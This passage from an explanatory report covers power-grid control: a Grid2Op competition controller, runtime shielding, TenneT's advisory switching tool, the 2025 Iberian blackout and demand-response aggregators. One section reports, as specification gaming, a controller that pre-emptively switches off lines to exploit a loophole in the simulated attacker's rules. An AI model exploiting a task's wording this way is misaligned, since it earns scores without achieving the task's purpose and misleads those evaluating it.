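minimise      1000·Σξ² + 50·Σc + 5·Σζ + 0.1·Σs² + 0.03·ΣΔP²

subject to    f̂ = f + Φ·(ΔP − c − s)
              |f̂| ≤ 0.95·f_max + ξ                      heavily loaded lines
              |f̂ after a planned outage| ≤ f_max + ζ    lines at risk
              Σ(ΔP − c − s) = 0
              all changes within the limits of the equipment
```

Here f is the present flow on each line, f̂ is the flow after the change, ΔP is the change in generator output, c is the curtailed renewable power and s is the power going into storage. The matrix Φ contains factors for how much each megawatt changes the flow on each line. If a line's factor is 0.4 for one generator and 0.1 for another, moving 50 MW from the first to the second lowers the flow on that line by 50 × 0.3 = 15 MW.

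The variables ξ and ζ let the plan violate a limit in exchange for a penalty, like the soft comfort limits in buildings. The weights give top priority to relieving present overloads, and they penalize curtailing renewable power far more than changing generators' output. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is best only among its neighbours.

Φ is a linear approximation, so the controller tests each candidate in a more exact simulation of the next ten minutes. It gives each simulated state a cost:

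```
cost = 200 · Σ w·(loading − 1)²     over overloaded lines
         − Σ (1 − loading)²         over all other lines
```

The weight w rises from 1 to 4 as an overloaded line gets closer to tripping. A line at 110% of its limit initially adds 200 × 0.1² = 2 to the score, rising to 8 just before it trips, while a line at 80% subtracts only 0.04. The controller takes the higher score from the two simulated steps, adds small penalties for curtailment and redispatch, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. It then adds actions in other regions if they lower the score further. Finally, if an overload persists and the chosen action would fail within 40 minutes, the controller looks for one that would last longer.

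This controller completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation round it scored higher, 72.93, despite completing fewer scenarios, 184, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found the reason. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five minutes available.

They also removed one component at a time and repeated 764 scenarios on their own computers.

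| Controller | Scenarios completed, of 764 |
|---|---|
| Complete controller | 706 |
| Without the optimisation above | 682 |
| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, an older optimiser from RTE | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |

The older optimiser did worse than doing nothing when it ran the grid alone, mostly because it called for changes that the generators could not deliver. But removing it from the complete controller hurt performance more than removing any of the other components tested. The complete controller applied the optimiser's proposals only after a simulation had confirmed that they helped.

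Earlier versions included learned components in three roles. A network that proposed extra actions improved the score too little for the test to detect. One that ranked the candidates only matched the hand-written cost formula, and one that chose actions directly got worse with training. Krame Kadurha and colleagues claim this only for the models and data they tried, but it fits the results on the small grid, where the search did well without learned guidance.

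### Switching lines off so that nobody attacks them

The complete controller also benefits from a gap in the rules. The opponent cancels a scheduled attack in a region if any line on its list for that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one listed line per region switched off whenever the grid seems able to spare it. The designers chose the three lines in advance, looking for those whose absence would strain the rest of the grid least.

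When Krame Kadurha and colleagues stopped the controller from opening these lines, the number of attacks that took place in the 764 scenarios rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed scenarios fell from 706 to 679. The controller completed 60 scenarios only when it could open the lines and 33 only when it could not. Opening lines weakens a grid, and the controller does it whenever loadings are low enough, without simulating the consequences.

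The same rule explains why a program that only reconnected lines completed fewer scenarios than one that did nothing. Repairing the damage made the region a valid target again, so the program that reconnected lines was attacked 3,513 times, compared with 1,226 for the one that did nothing. In a real grid, restoring a line after a fault is normally the right response.

AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well by exploiting the wording of its task instead of achieving the task's purpose. Usually a learning program finds such a loophole by accident, but here engineers found it, used it deliberately and reported its effect.

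The gain from preventing attacks probably would not carry over to a real adversary. An attacker who finds one line out of service can pick another, and the grid then has less spare capacity to absorb the loss. Krame Kadurha and colleagues make this point themselves and suggest testing against attackers that adapt. Storm damage isn't limited to a list of lines either. Most of the controller's success does not depend on preventing attacks, since it completed 89% of the local scenarios without doing so. But the opponent in that test struck on a random schedule and favoured heavily loaded lines, which is still much easier to handle than one that plans ahead.

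### Checking each action before it runs

Runtime shielding is a safety layer that simulates every proposed action and blocks those that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a simple version in Grid2Op. The learned policy chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the chosen action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

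In one test on a 14-bus grid, a line failed and the controllers had to keep the grid running for 200 steps, less than 17 hours. A basic learned policy lasted an average of 50 steps without the shield and 158 with it, and the shield intervened about 24 times per scenario. A policy trained to choose among broader switching goals, also with a shield, lasted all 200 steps. Its shield intervened only once in every four scenarios, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy.

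Peak loading with the shielded basic policy still averaged 114% of the limit, which contradicts Malik's description of the shield as enforcing hard limits whatever the policy does. After a line failure, even doing nothing may cause an overload, and a shield that can only refuse actions cannot supply a safe one. Checking only one step ahead also misses actions that cause trouble 20 minutes later.

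On a larger grid, the unshielded basic policy also lasted all 200 steps, so the test could not show whether the shield helped with survival. The policy's average peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. Longer scenarios with more failures would be a better test.

### What control rooms use

The transmission operators with the most developed tools use them for advice. Even the 2022 AlphaZero entry included a design for an assistant that suggests actions within a second and leaves the decision to the human operator.

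TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses a program in advisory mode to recommend which couplers to open and when. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, December 2024) describes the program, built for the evening security check, when operators examine whether the next day's forecast would overload the grid. The program covers one business day and nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid with many new solar parks.

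The full method has several stages:

1. Calculate the flows for every permitted layout and hour, including after each single failure, with a fast approximation.
2. Keep the layouts that stay within the limits for the longest periods.
3. Combine them into plans for the whole day, giving different weights to line loading, the number of switching actions and the number of open couplers.
4. Select 20 to 30 plans that differ from each other.
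5. Check these with the more exact software that the control room already uses, and show the operator a table of their advantages and drawbacks.

One rule requires at least two lines on each busbar of a split substation, which would exclude the layout in the wind-farm example.

Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. A line at 115% of its limit would drop to between 92% and 103.5%, so switching alone would not always bring it below the limit. The researchers also found the plans clearly better than those operators often consider. These findings come from the software's developers, who left the analysis of many congested days to a later article.

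For the first deployment, TenneT ran the first four stages listed above separately on past days and agreed on a fixed shortlist of plans with the operators, to be revised perhaps once a month. Each evening the tool only checked how the shortlisted plans would perform the next day. Recalculating everything each day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans every evening.

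A few months later, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) still classed GridOptions as full human control with AI assistance. The group, which includes Viebahn, would consider giving the software more autonomy only after it had proved reliable and easy to explain. They say it still lacks, among other things, a measure of how uncertain each recommendation is.

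Better algorithms have since made the calculation faster. Groeneveld and colleagues, who include TenneT staff, narrow the search by relying on operators' preference for few changes in a day. With five changes, there are only 33,649 ways to divide 24 hours into six blocks, and a computer can look up the best layout for each block. Once the flows for all layouts are available, their program finds every plan worth considering in under three minutes.

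The test used real data from one badly congested day. With all couplers closed, a single failure could have loaded a line to up to 144% of its limit. The best plan brought this down to about 80% with five changes, and some plans kept it below 100% with only one. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans by random variation and selection, found no plan below 100% in half an hour. The calculation assumed a perfect forecast and ignored voltage problems, so an operator would still have to check any plan before using it.

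How much money such tools could save depends on what operators already do. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* used real planning data and found that optimised switching could, in theory, cut the quantity it minimised by up to 50.7%. But the switching that German operators had planned by hand already achieved about 70% of that reduction, so comparing the software with a grid that does no switching would overstate its benefit.

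Some of the remaining gap may consist of layouts that operators have good reasons to reject. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators computed layouts and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The researchers then turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser.

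## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A grid can collapse even when its power stations produce more than enough. On the morning of 28 April 2025, Spain was exporting about 5 GW, and the trade outlet Digital Substation notes that the grid met the N-1 criterion in the operators' calculations. At 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all supply. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people. Operators restored the whole Portuguese grid at 00:22 the next day and the Spanish transmission grid at about 04:00.

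ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, who published their final report on 20 March 2026. The blackout began with rising voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade of generators disconnecting while voltage rose.

### Voltage and reactive power

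Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage differs from one substation to the next, so each region needs local equipment to keep voltage within limits. Excessive voltage damages equipment, so relays disconnect a plant before that happens.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy only moves back and forth between power stations and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, transformers and motors. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). It delivers no net energy to customers, but equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

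A power line does both. Its electric field supplies reactive power and its magnetic field absorbs it, so the net supply is roughly:

```
Q = V² · B − (P/V)² · X
```

V is the voltage, P is the power the line carries, and B and X are constants of the line. For a 400 kV line 100 km long, plausible values are B = 0.00036 siemens and X = 30 ohms. When this line carries 600 MW, it supplies 58 Mvar and absorbs 68 Mvar, a net absorption of 10 Mvar. When the flow halves to 300 MW, the line absorbs a quarter as much, 17 Mvar, and so supplies a net 41 Mvar. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage, and the higher voltage increases their supply further.

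Operators can counter rising voltage with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and are either on or off. Gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants can adjust their absorption continuously. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in a constant ratio to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a solar farm absorbs about 20 Mvar when it produces 100 MW but only about 10 Mvar when it produces 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs more absorption.

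A grid with plenty of generation can fail because of high voltage. When a relay disconnects a plant because the voltage is too high, the plant stops absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rises at neighbouring plants, and their relays disconnect them too.

### Ninety seconds

The day's first serious problem was low voltage. At 12:03 power and voltage began to oscillate, about once every 1.6 seconds. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, gives voltages between 375 and 410 kV during these swings. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which large parts of the European grid swung against each other.

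Control-room staff in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, reconnecting lines, reducing exports and setting the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed 1,000 MW. Spanish operators also disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low. The oscillations died down, but all these actions except fixing the link's power tended to raise the voltage. To cut exports, the operators accepted the cheapest offers to reduce output. These came mostly from solar plants in the south, which then absorbed less reactive power.

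At 12:22 the voltage started to climb and the operators began reconnecting reactors. They also chose a gas plant in Andalusia to help with voltage control, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

The table combines Red Eléctrica's account with the panel's figures, as reported in Power Magazine and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The last column shows how long a person had before the next step.

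| Time | Event | Who or what acted | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two main oscillations; exports cut, lines switched in, reactors switched off | Operators | Minutes |
| 12:22–12:32 | Voltage rises | Operators, reconnecting reactors by hand | 10 minutes |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW; local networks lose about 525 MW more | Plant controllers, partly following new schedules; protection in small solar inverters; some causes unknown | 57 seconds |
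| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, 355 MW lost | Protective relay | 19 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar lost near Badajoz | Protective relays | 1 second |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar lost in five provinces | Mostly protective relays | 1 second |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe; relays cut off customers | Automatic defence plans | 2 seconds |
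| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip | Protective relays | 3 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting | Automatic equipment | None |

The disconnections in the table and the 525 MW from local networks add up to just over 2.5 GW in 78 seconds, about a tenth of the 25.6 GW of demand that Spain then lost.

The automatic disconnection of customers, which had helped save the British grid in 2019, worked as designed here but did not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation. It also reduces the load on the lines, which EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says may have made the overvoltage worse. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies with plants on this grid, sponsored the review by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry.

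The voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so this overvoltage did not qualify as one.

### What the panel blamed

The panel found no single root cause. It named a combination of weaknesses, most of them in voltage control.

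Conventional plants did less to control voltage than the operator had counted on. Several large generators reached their required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules allowed deviations 25% of the time, set no standard for how a plant should respond to fast changes, and imposed no financial penalty. EPRI also reports that fewer large voltage-controlling generators were connected that day than on any other day that year. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to slides on the panel's earlier factual report, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), another unit replaced it overnight, but Red Eléctrica decided in the morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

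The fixed power factor of wind and solar plants made the swings larger. At 0.98, the strongest setting EPRI mentions, the 500 MW reduction after 12:32 would have cut reactive power absorption by about 100 Mvar.

Many relays were set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules required plants to tolerate, or without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The usual upper limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV.

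The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on the transmission side was just 417.9 kV. EPRI's likely explanation is that the voltage rose too quickly for the transformer to compensate. Transformers at such sites adjust their ratio in steps to hold the voltage steady on the plant's side, but the first step typically comes after a delay of 10 to 60 seconds. If the grid voltage rises by 15 kV in 30 seconds, the voltage on the plant's side can reach the trip setting before the transformer adjusts.

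Solar installations below 1 MW were largely invisible to both transmission and distribution operators, and neither could control them. Red Eléctrica estimates that nearly 700 MW of their output disappeared at around 12:22, but the control room could see this only as an increase in demand. The panel had to reconstruct the installations' behaviour from two inverter manufacturers' data.

The panel's mandate excluded liability. The parties still disagree about it, and each can cite some of the panel's findings. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames conventional plants for not absorbing reactive power and says the disconnection that triggered the incident was incorrect. In a statement quoted by the Energy Institute, the utilities' association Aelec replied that Red Eléctrica was responsible for providing enough means of voltage control. A Spanish government inquiry criticised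 both sides, according to Power Technology.

### The argument over renewables

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout also raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. These doubts have some basis. Solar output was high and concentrated in the south-west, few conventional generators were running, and the first large plants to disconnect were mostly solar and wind. The panel attributes the first oscillation to unstable power converters in southern Spain, and Red Eléctrica traces it to one solar plant in Badajoz.

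The panel's central finding was that voltage control was ineffective. In its simulations, even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe, which weakens a common argument for more conventional plants. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that renewable plants can regulate voltage but that Spanish rules did not require it. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Conventional plants that stayed connected and regulated voltage properly would have helped that day, and so would solar plants set to regulate voltage. The evidence that Spain integrated its solar plants poorly is much stronger than the evidence that a grid cannot run on them.

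The panel recommends that generators regulate voltage dynamically wherever possible and that Spain keep its grid between 380 and 420 kV. Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically, check the relay settings of power plants, and monitor in real time how much reactive power they can still supply or absorb. Small solar units should stay connected during short periods of high voltage, and large plants should change their output more smoothly. Emergency plans, which until now have been built mainly around falling frequency, should also respond to fast voltage changes. The recommendations are voluntary, though ENTSO-E says the solutions can already be deployed with existing technology.

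On 12 June 2025, Spain revised its voltage-control procedure so that renewable plants could take part, according to a statement by industry associations published by Strategic Energy Europe. The change had not yet been fully implemented when the associations issued the statement, after the factual report of October 2025.

### Could better software have prevented it?

Automatic switching of shunt reactors is the best candidate. At 12:32 about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected, and EPRI notes that many of the idle reactors were in the south. Operators had to decide to connect them and then switch them manually, and they ran out of time. A local controller can connect reactors by measuring the voltage and closing a switch, without forecasts or machine learning. The French operator RTE has such controllers on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, after a fault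 that lasted seven seconds, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

The panel's simulations show that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, so automatic reactors would plausibly have been enough, though their settings would have mattered. A controller set to act at 435 kV, the Spanish limit, would have done nothing near Granada before the transformer tripped at 417.9 kV. One with a much lower threshold might have switched reactors on and off repeatedly during the oscillations. Dynamic voltage control at the wind and solar plants would have avoided this problem by adjusting continuously. To provide it, the plants needed new settings and permission more than smarter control systems.

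Earlier in the day, predictive software with a good voltage model, such as a model predictive controller, might have calculated that the measures used to damp the oscillations would raise the voltage. It could then have chosen which plants to turn down by their effect on the grid as well as by price. It would also have had to keep up with the operators' changes. EPRI counts more than one hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, staff disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Analysis tools in control rooms typically update every 5 to 15 minutes, so their results can be out of date. The public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

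Some remedies needed an even earlier decision. For the Andalusian gas plant to be running at 12:32, someone had to give the order by 11:02. The voltage jumped by about 30 kV at some substations between 11:04 and 11:09, so a program that reacted to that jump at once would still have been a few minutes late. It would have had to act on the smaller fluctuations from 10:30, or on the missing generator the night before. Hydroelectric plants start much faster. EPRI asks why nobody brought more of them online, and the public reports contain no answer.

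Other gaps were beyond any controller in the control room. It could not have measured or commanded the small solar units. It could have predicted that a relay would trip below the legal threshold only if somebody had checked the setting and entered it into the model. Spain had only one STATCOM, an electronic device that adjusts reactive power within a fraction of a second, and the two direct-current converter links that could do similar work were in the north. After 12:33:16, only equipment already installed and configured on site could have acted in time.

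Even the people in charge also had limited authority. In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, transmission operators discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and cited the market's price order as an obstacle to starting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether the operators believed they could depart from that order. An advisory program could have recommended starting an expensive plant at 10:30, but someone would still have needed the authority to do so.

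## Shifting electricity use to match wind and sun

Grid operators have traditionally adjusted generation to follow demand. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so operators increasingly want demand to adjust to supply as well. An electric car parked at home from 6 pm to 7 am may need only two hours of charging, and its owner rarely cares when during the night it charges. Engineers use the term "flexible demand" for electricity use that people can postpone or reduce without losing much.

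One electric car is too small for a control room to manage, so companies called aggregators control thousands of cars, batteries, heat pumps or computers and sell their combined response to the grid. The industry calls such a fleet a virtual power plant because it can stand in for a power station.

### How an aggregator works

California's Demand Side Grid Support programme pays aggregators to discharge home batteries on evenings when power is scarce. The California Energy Commission's *Staff Analysis of the DSGS Program 2024 Performance Data* (2025) sets out many of its rules, which follow the usual steps of the business with one exception:

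1. Owners enrol and let the aggregator control their batteries. By October 2025 the aggregators put their enrolled capacity at 768 MW.
2. The aggregator forecasts how much the fleet can deliver. In Britain, NESO has built one model of how much flexibility households have available and another of how much they are likely to deliver.
3. Normally the aggregator then bids an amount and a price into a market. California's battery scheme uses a fixed trigger instead: the batteries discharge when the day-ahead price exceeds $200 per MWh, or in a grid emergency.
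4. The aggregator commands the batteries to discharge during the most expensive consecutive hours between 4 and 9 pm.
5. The batteries report their output, and the programme subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what they would have delivered anyway.
6. The programme pays for the remainder. pv magazine USA's *California’s home batteries are replacing gas plants and saving hundreds of millions* (2025) gives rates of $62.10 to $82.80 per kilowatt a year. Sunrun, the largest aggregator, says it pays owners up to $150 per battery each season.

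### Prices or commands

The alternative to commands is a price that changes hourly, with each household's own software responding to it. This needs no central controller, but similar software reacts to the same price in the same way. If 100,000 cars all start charging at 7 kW when the price drops, demand rises by 700 MW at once, which lowers the grid's frequency, just as the failure of a 700 MW power station would.

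Local equipment may overload even when the national grid does not. In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth (2026) reviewed 19 studies of home batteries that respond to prices, and almost all found new peaks in local demand. In a simulation of 74 German homes, the combined peak rose from 105 to 263 kW. The one field experiment covered 708 battery installations in low-income British households, with a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 am. Average imports from the grid peaked at 2 am, about 40% above the evening peak before the batteries were installed.

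Hirth argues that the simulations exaggerate the problem because they treat the price as fixed. When many batteries charge in a cheap hour, they raise the wholesale price, which makes other hours more attractive. In Hirth's own simulation, based on German data with a battery in half of all households, the highest combined import rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% when prices responded to charging.

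That result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers will respond, because the price is fixed once households receive it. If two hours cost almost the same, a tiny difference can send every identical battery to one of them. When retailers anticipate this and bid for more electricity in that hour, its price rises and the batteries all move to the other. An aggregator avoids the problem by assigning batteries to hours directly. The result can also fail when batteries are concentrated in one suburb, because they can overload the local grid without moving the national price much.

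NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 33,060 electric-car drivers, run in summer 2025 by the energy supplier OVO and the charging company Ohme. One group's cars responded automatically when NESO wanted demand to rise or fall, and their drivers were not paid for taking part. Compared with cars left out of these events, these cars used 37% (OVO) or 10% (Ohme) more power when NESO wanted extra demand, and 24% (OVO) or 48% (Ohme) less when it wanted a reduction.

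Other groups also received up to £5 a week for plugging in more often or adjusting their settings. The payments raised the response to requests for extra demand by a further 20–36% but did not clearly reduce demand any further when NESO wanted less. NESO suspects the companies were already avoiding the hours when it wanted less charging.

### Staggered starts and the rebound

Suppose each of the 100,000 cars needs 14 kWh, which takes two hours at 7 kW, and can charge at any time between 11 pm and 7 am.

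| Starting rule | Highest demand |
|---|---|
| All start at 11 pm | 700 MW, immediately |
| Each starts at a random time in the first 30 minutes | 700 MW, after 30 minutes |
| Each starts at a random time in the first six hours | About 233 MW |
| Four equal groups charge one after another | 175 MW |

A short random delay slows the rise to about 23 MW per minute, which gives power stations time to increase their output. It does not lower the peak, because every car is still charging half an hour later. Random delays work without any communication between the cars.

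Charging cars in staggered groups spreads demand more evenly over the night, but a coordinator has to know when each car must be ready. A car's laxity is the time it can still wait before it must start charging. For example, a car that needs two hours of charging and leaves in five has a laxity of three hours. *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging* (2025) describes an aggregator that uses laxity to schedule charging and protect a local transformer. The simulation assumed that all 126 households owned an electric car and accepted central control, which a real programme cannot count on.

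Postponed demand also comes back. Suppose 10,000 cars plug in every hour and each charges for two hours, so 20,000 are always charging and together use 140 MW. The aggregator pauses them all for an hour. When the pause ends, those 20,000 cars and the 10,000 that arrived during it all start charging, and demand jumps to 210 MW. The aggregator can reduce this jump, called the rebound, by restarting the cars in groups. Heat pumps cause a rebound too, because houses cool down while the pumps are paused.

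Demand can also peak before a period of high prices. In one German simulation in Hirth's review, households knew in advance which hours would be expensive, so their batteries charged beforehand. This moved the year's highest demand to one of those earlier hours.

### Measuring California's home batteries

On 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California discharged together from 7 to 9 pm. *Assessing VPP Performance* (Hledik, Peters and Lohiya, 2025) puts their average output at 535 MW. According to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test*, a slightly revised figure of 539 MW was about 1.9% of peak demand after subtracting wind and solar. Hledik and colleagues work for the consultancy Brattle, and Sunrun and Tesla commissioned the analysis and supplied the data. The 535 MW is raw output, so it includes power that some of the batteries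 would have supplied to their own homes that evening anyway.

The state's staff used a stricter measure, counting only the output above the batteries' average for the same hour on days without an event. The California Energy Commission's *Revised Demand Side Grid Support Program Staff Workshop Presentation Slides* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the programme's home batteries added an average of 411 MW during events in July 2025, 269 MW in September and 453 MW in October.

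The late-summer drop came when households were using their batteries more themselves. On ordinary August weekdays, the average home battery delivered 3.1 kW between 7 and 8 pm, up from 1.4 kW in July. If a battery delivers 5 kW during an event but would have delivered 3 kW anyway, the grid gains only 2 kW.

The programme's payments did not reflect this. Its rules set the baseline by a fixed formula for some batteries and at zero for the rest. In August and September 2025, only about half of the capacity that counted for payment was additional. *Demand Side Grid Support Program Guidelines* (Emery, 2026) presented revised rules that use a measured baseline instead and allow large fleets to stagger their test events. The budget available at that point covered about 241 MW for 2026, roughly half of what the batteries had added the previous October.

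During a heatwave on 9 September 2026, the batteries delivered more than 580 MW, according to Sunrun (2026). About 110,000 Tesla batteries and 30,000 from other makers took part in the three-hour event. The 580 MW figure is a peak reported by the companies themselves, so it cannot be compared directly with the two-hour average of 535 MW in 2025.

### A data centre that slows down on command

Data centres can also postpone work, particularly the training of AI models, which can stop at a saved state and resume later. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), Williams, Colangelo and colleagues tested this for five days on a 130 kW cluster of 96 graphics processors in London. Their software limited the processors' power and paused low-priority jobs whenever National Grid or EPRI requested a reduction, sometimes without warning.

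In one test, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others, it cut power by 40% in about a minute, or held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. The software met all of its more than 200 power targets. Williams and colleagues judged success by whether the cluster reached the requested power, so their result, unlike California's, does not depend on an estimated baseline.

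The measurements came from the processors' own sensors, checked against power meters on the equipment racks. But 13 of the 18 authors work for Emerald AI, which makes the software. The jobs only imitated those of real customers, so the trial did not measure what customers would accept or how much they would want to be paid for delays. The trial was also tiny, since 40% of 130 kW is about 0.05 MW.

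The 40-second test replayed the British power cut of August 2019. A data centre that responded in 40 seconds would have been too slow for the first fall in frequency, which lasted 25 seconds, but it could have helped before relays cut off customers after 76 seconds. To match the 931 MW of demand that the relays disconnected, data centres with a combined demand of about 3.1 GW would each have had to cut their use by 30%.

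An earlier trial in Phoenix, described in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), cut the power of a 256-processor cluster by 25% for three hours. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists much larger commercial contracts between Google and five US utilities, for 1 GW of demand response, but these only show what Google has promised.

### Relieving a local grid with few measurements

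Aggregators usually respond to the needs of the whole grid, but the cables in a residential street have their own limits. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to reduce solar output, car charging and heat-pump use when voltages or cable loads leave their permitted range. The group, which includes researchers from RWTH Aachen University and the energy company E.ON, simulated a real German street-level grid with the higher numbers of solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps expected in future. The controller could measure and control only 10% of the connection points.

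An earlier version used one neural network both to detect problems and to solve them. It sometimes cut power when nothing was wrong and cut too little when the problem was serious. The researchers therefore added a separate classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The network now acts only when the classifier detects a violated limit, and it trains almost entirely on such cases. Its training reward is negative while any limit is violated and positive once the violation is gone, and the positive reward is higher the less power the network has cut.

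The researchers then added random errors to the measurements, based on the manufacturer's stated accuracy. In a separate test, they trained a controller on a model of the grid in which every cable's electrical properties were off by random amounts, typically around 5%, and tested it on the correct model.

| Test | Reduction in total violations | Violations the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate measurements and model | 98.9% | 0.3% |
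| Measurement errors | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Faulty grid model | 79.6% | 9.2% |
| Accurate, without the classifier | 90.9% | – |

The faulty model caused more problems because it tended to show higher voltages than the real grid had, so the controller learned to intervene too little. The controller left 301 of 726 violations at least partly unresolved with the faulty model, compared with 60 under accurate conditions, though most of the unresolved violations were small. This problem is realistic because grid companies often have incomplete records of old cables.

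Even under accurate conditions, the controller cut up to twice as much power as an optimiser with complete information. The tests simulated a single grid, without communication delays or unresponsive devices. Hoppe and colleagues say practical use would also need a validated grid model and safeguards.

### What households keep

When a car charges overnight, its owner is asleep and can't supervise the software, so the owner has to set its limits beforehand. Drivers in the CrowdFlex trials chose how full the battery had to be and by what time, and the companies could reschedule charging only within those limits.

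Drivers can also withdraw their cars by not plugging them in. Payments increased the time that cars spent plugged in by 18–26% in the winter trial of 2024–25 and by 26–41% in summer 2025. Many cars had therefore been unplugged for hours when the companies could have managed their charging. OVO also paid some drivers £1, up to twice a week, to change the time by which their car had to be ready. Drivers accepted later times, but the changes were probably too small to make charging noticeably more flexible.

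NESO's summary does not report how often drivers overrode a command while their car was plugged in. But its averages include people who lost interest after signing up, so the measured effects already reflect some participants ignoring the scheme.

Battery owners divide their capacity among backup power, their own evening use and the grid. During events in 2024, California's home batteries discharged at an average of 56% of their rated power. The California Energy Commission warns against treating the share given to the grid as a measure of performance, because owners bought the batteries for other purposes too. Its staff have proposed a limit of 60 event hours per season, not counting tests.

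### Privacy and unequal benefit

Frequent readings from a battery or charger can show when people come home, cook or go on holiday. The connection that carries the readings could also give an attacker control of the device. Paying households more accurately for shifting their electricity use makes the privacy problem worse, because measuring their normal use requires data from ordinary days as well as from the times when they are asked to shift it.

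One way to protect privacy is to remove names before sharing the data, as California did when it published battery readings for all participants in the 2024 season. But someone who knows when a family was away might still recognise its record. Collecting less data protects privacy better, and the simulation by Hoppe and colleagues suggests a local controller can work with measurements from a tenth of the connection points.

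The other objection is that the payments go to people who can afford a battery or an electric car and have somewhere to install the equipment. Supporters reply that everyone's bills fall if batteries replace expensive power stations. Brattle's *The Demand Side Grid Support Program* (2025) estimates that Californian electricity customers as a whole would save up to $206 million net over four years. Sunrun and Tesla commissioned this estimate too. pv magazine USA reports that $178 million in payments to households would replace $220–399 million in payments to gas plants. At the low end of that range, net savings are only about $20 million after administrative costs. Brattle also published the estimate before the state's staff reported how little of the paid capacity was additional in August and September.

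The Vermont utility Green Mountain Power estimates that 90 MW from home and utility-owned batteries saved all its customers about $6 million in a single peak hour in July 2026, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *GMP’s growing stored energy network delivered $6M in savings* (2026).

Programmes can also install the equipment in poorer homes, as the British battery experiment did. NESO's *CrowdFlex publishes latest results and insights from large-scale domestic flexibility trials* describes another option for households without it, in which customers themselves run their washing machines and dishwashers later. That requires somebody to be free to change their routine, and NESO separately analyses the experiences of vulnerable households and those that face barriers to shifting their demand.

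## Heating and cooling controlled by learned models

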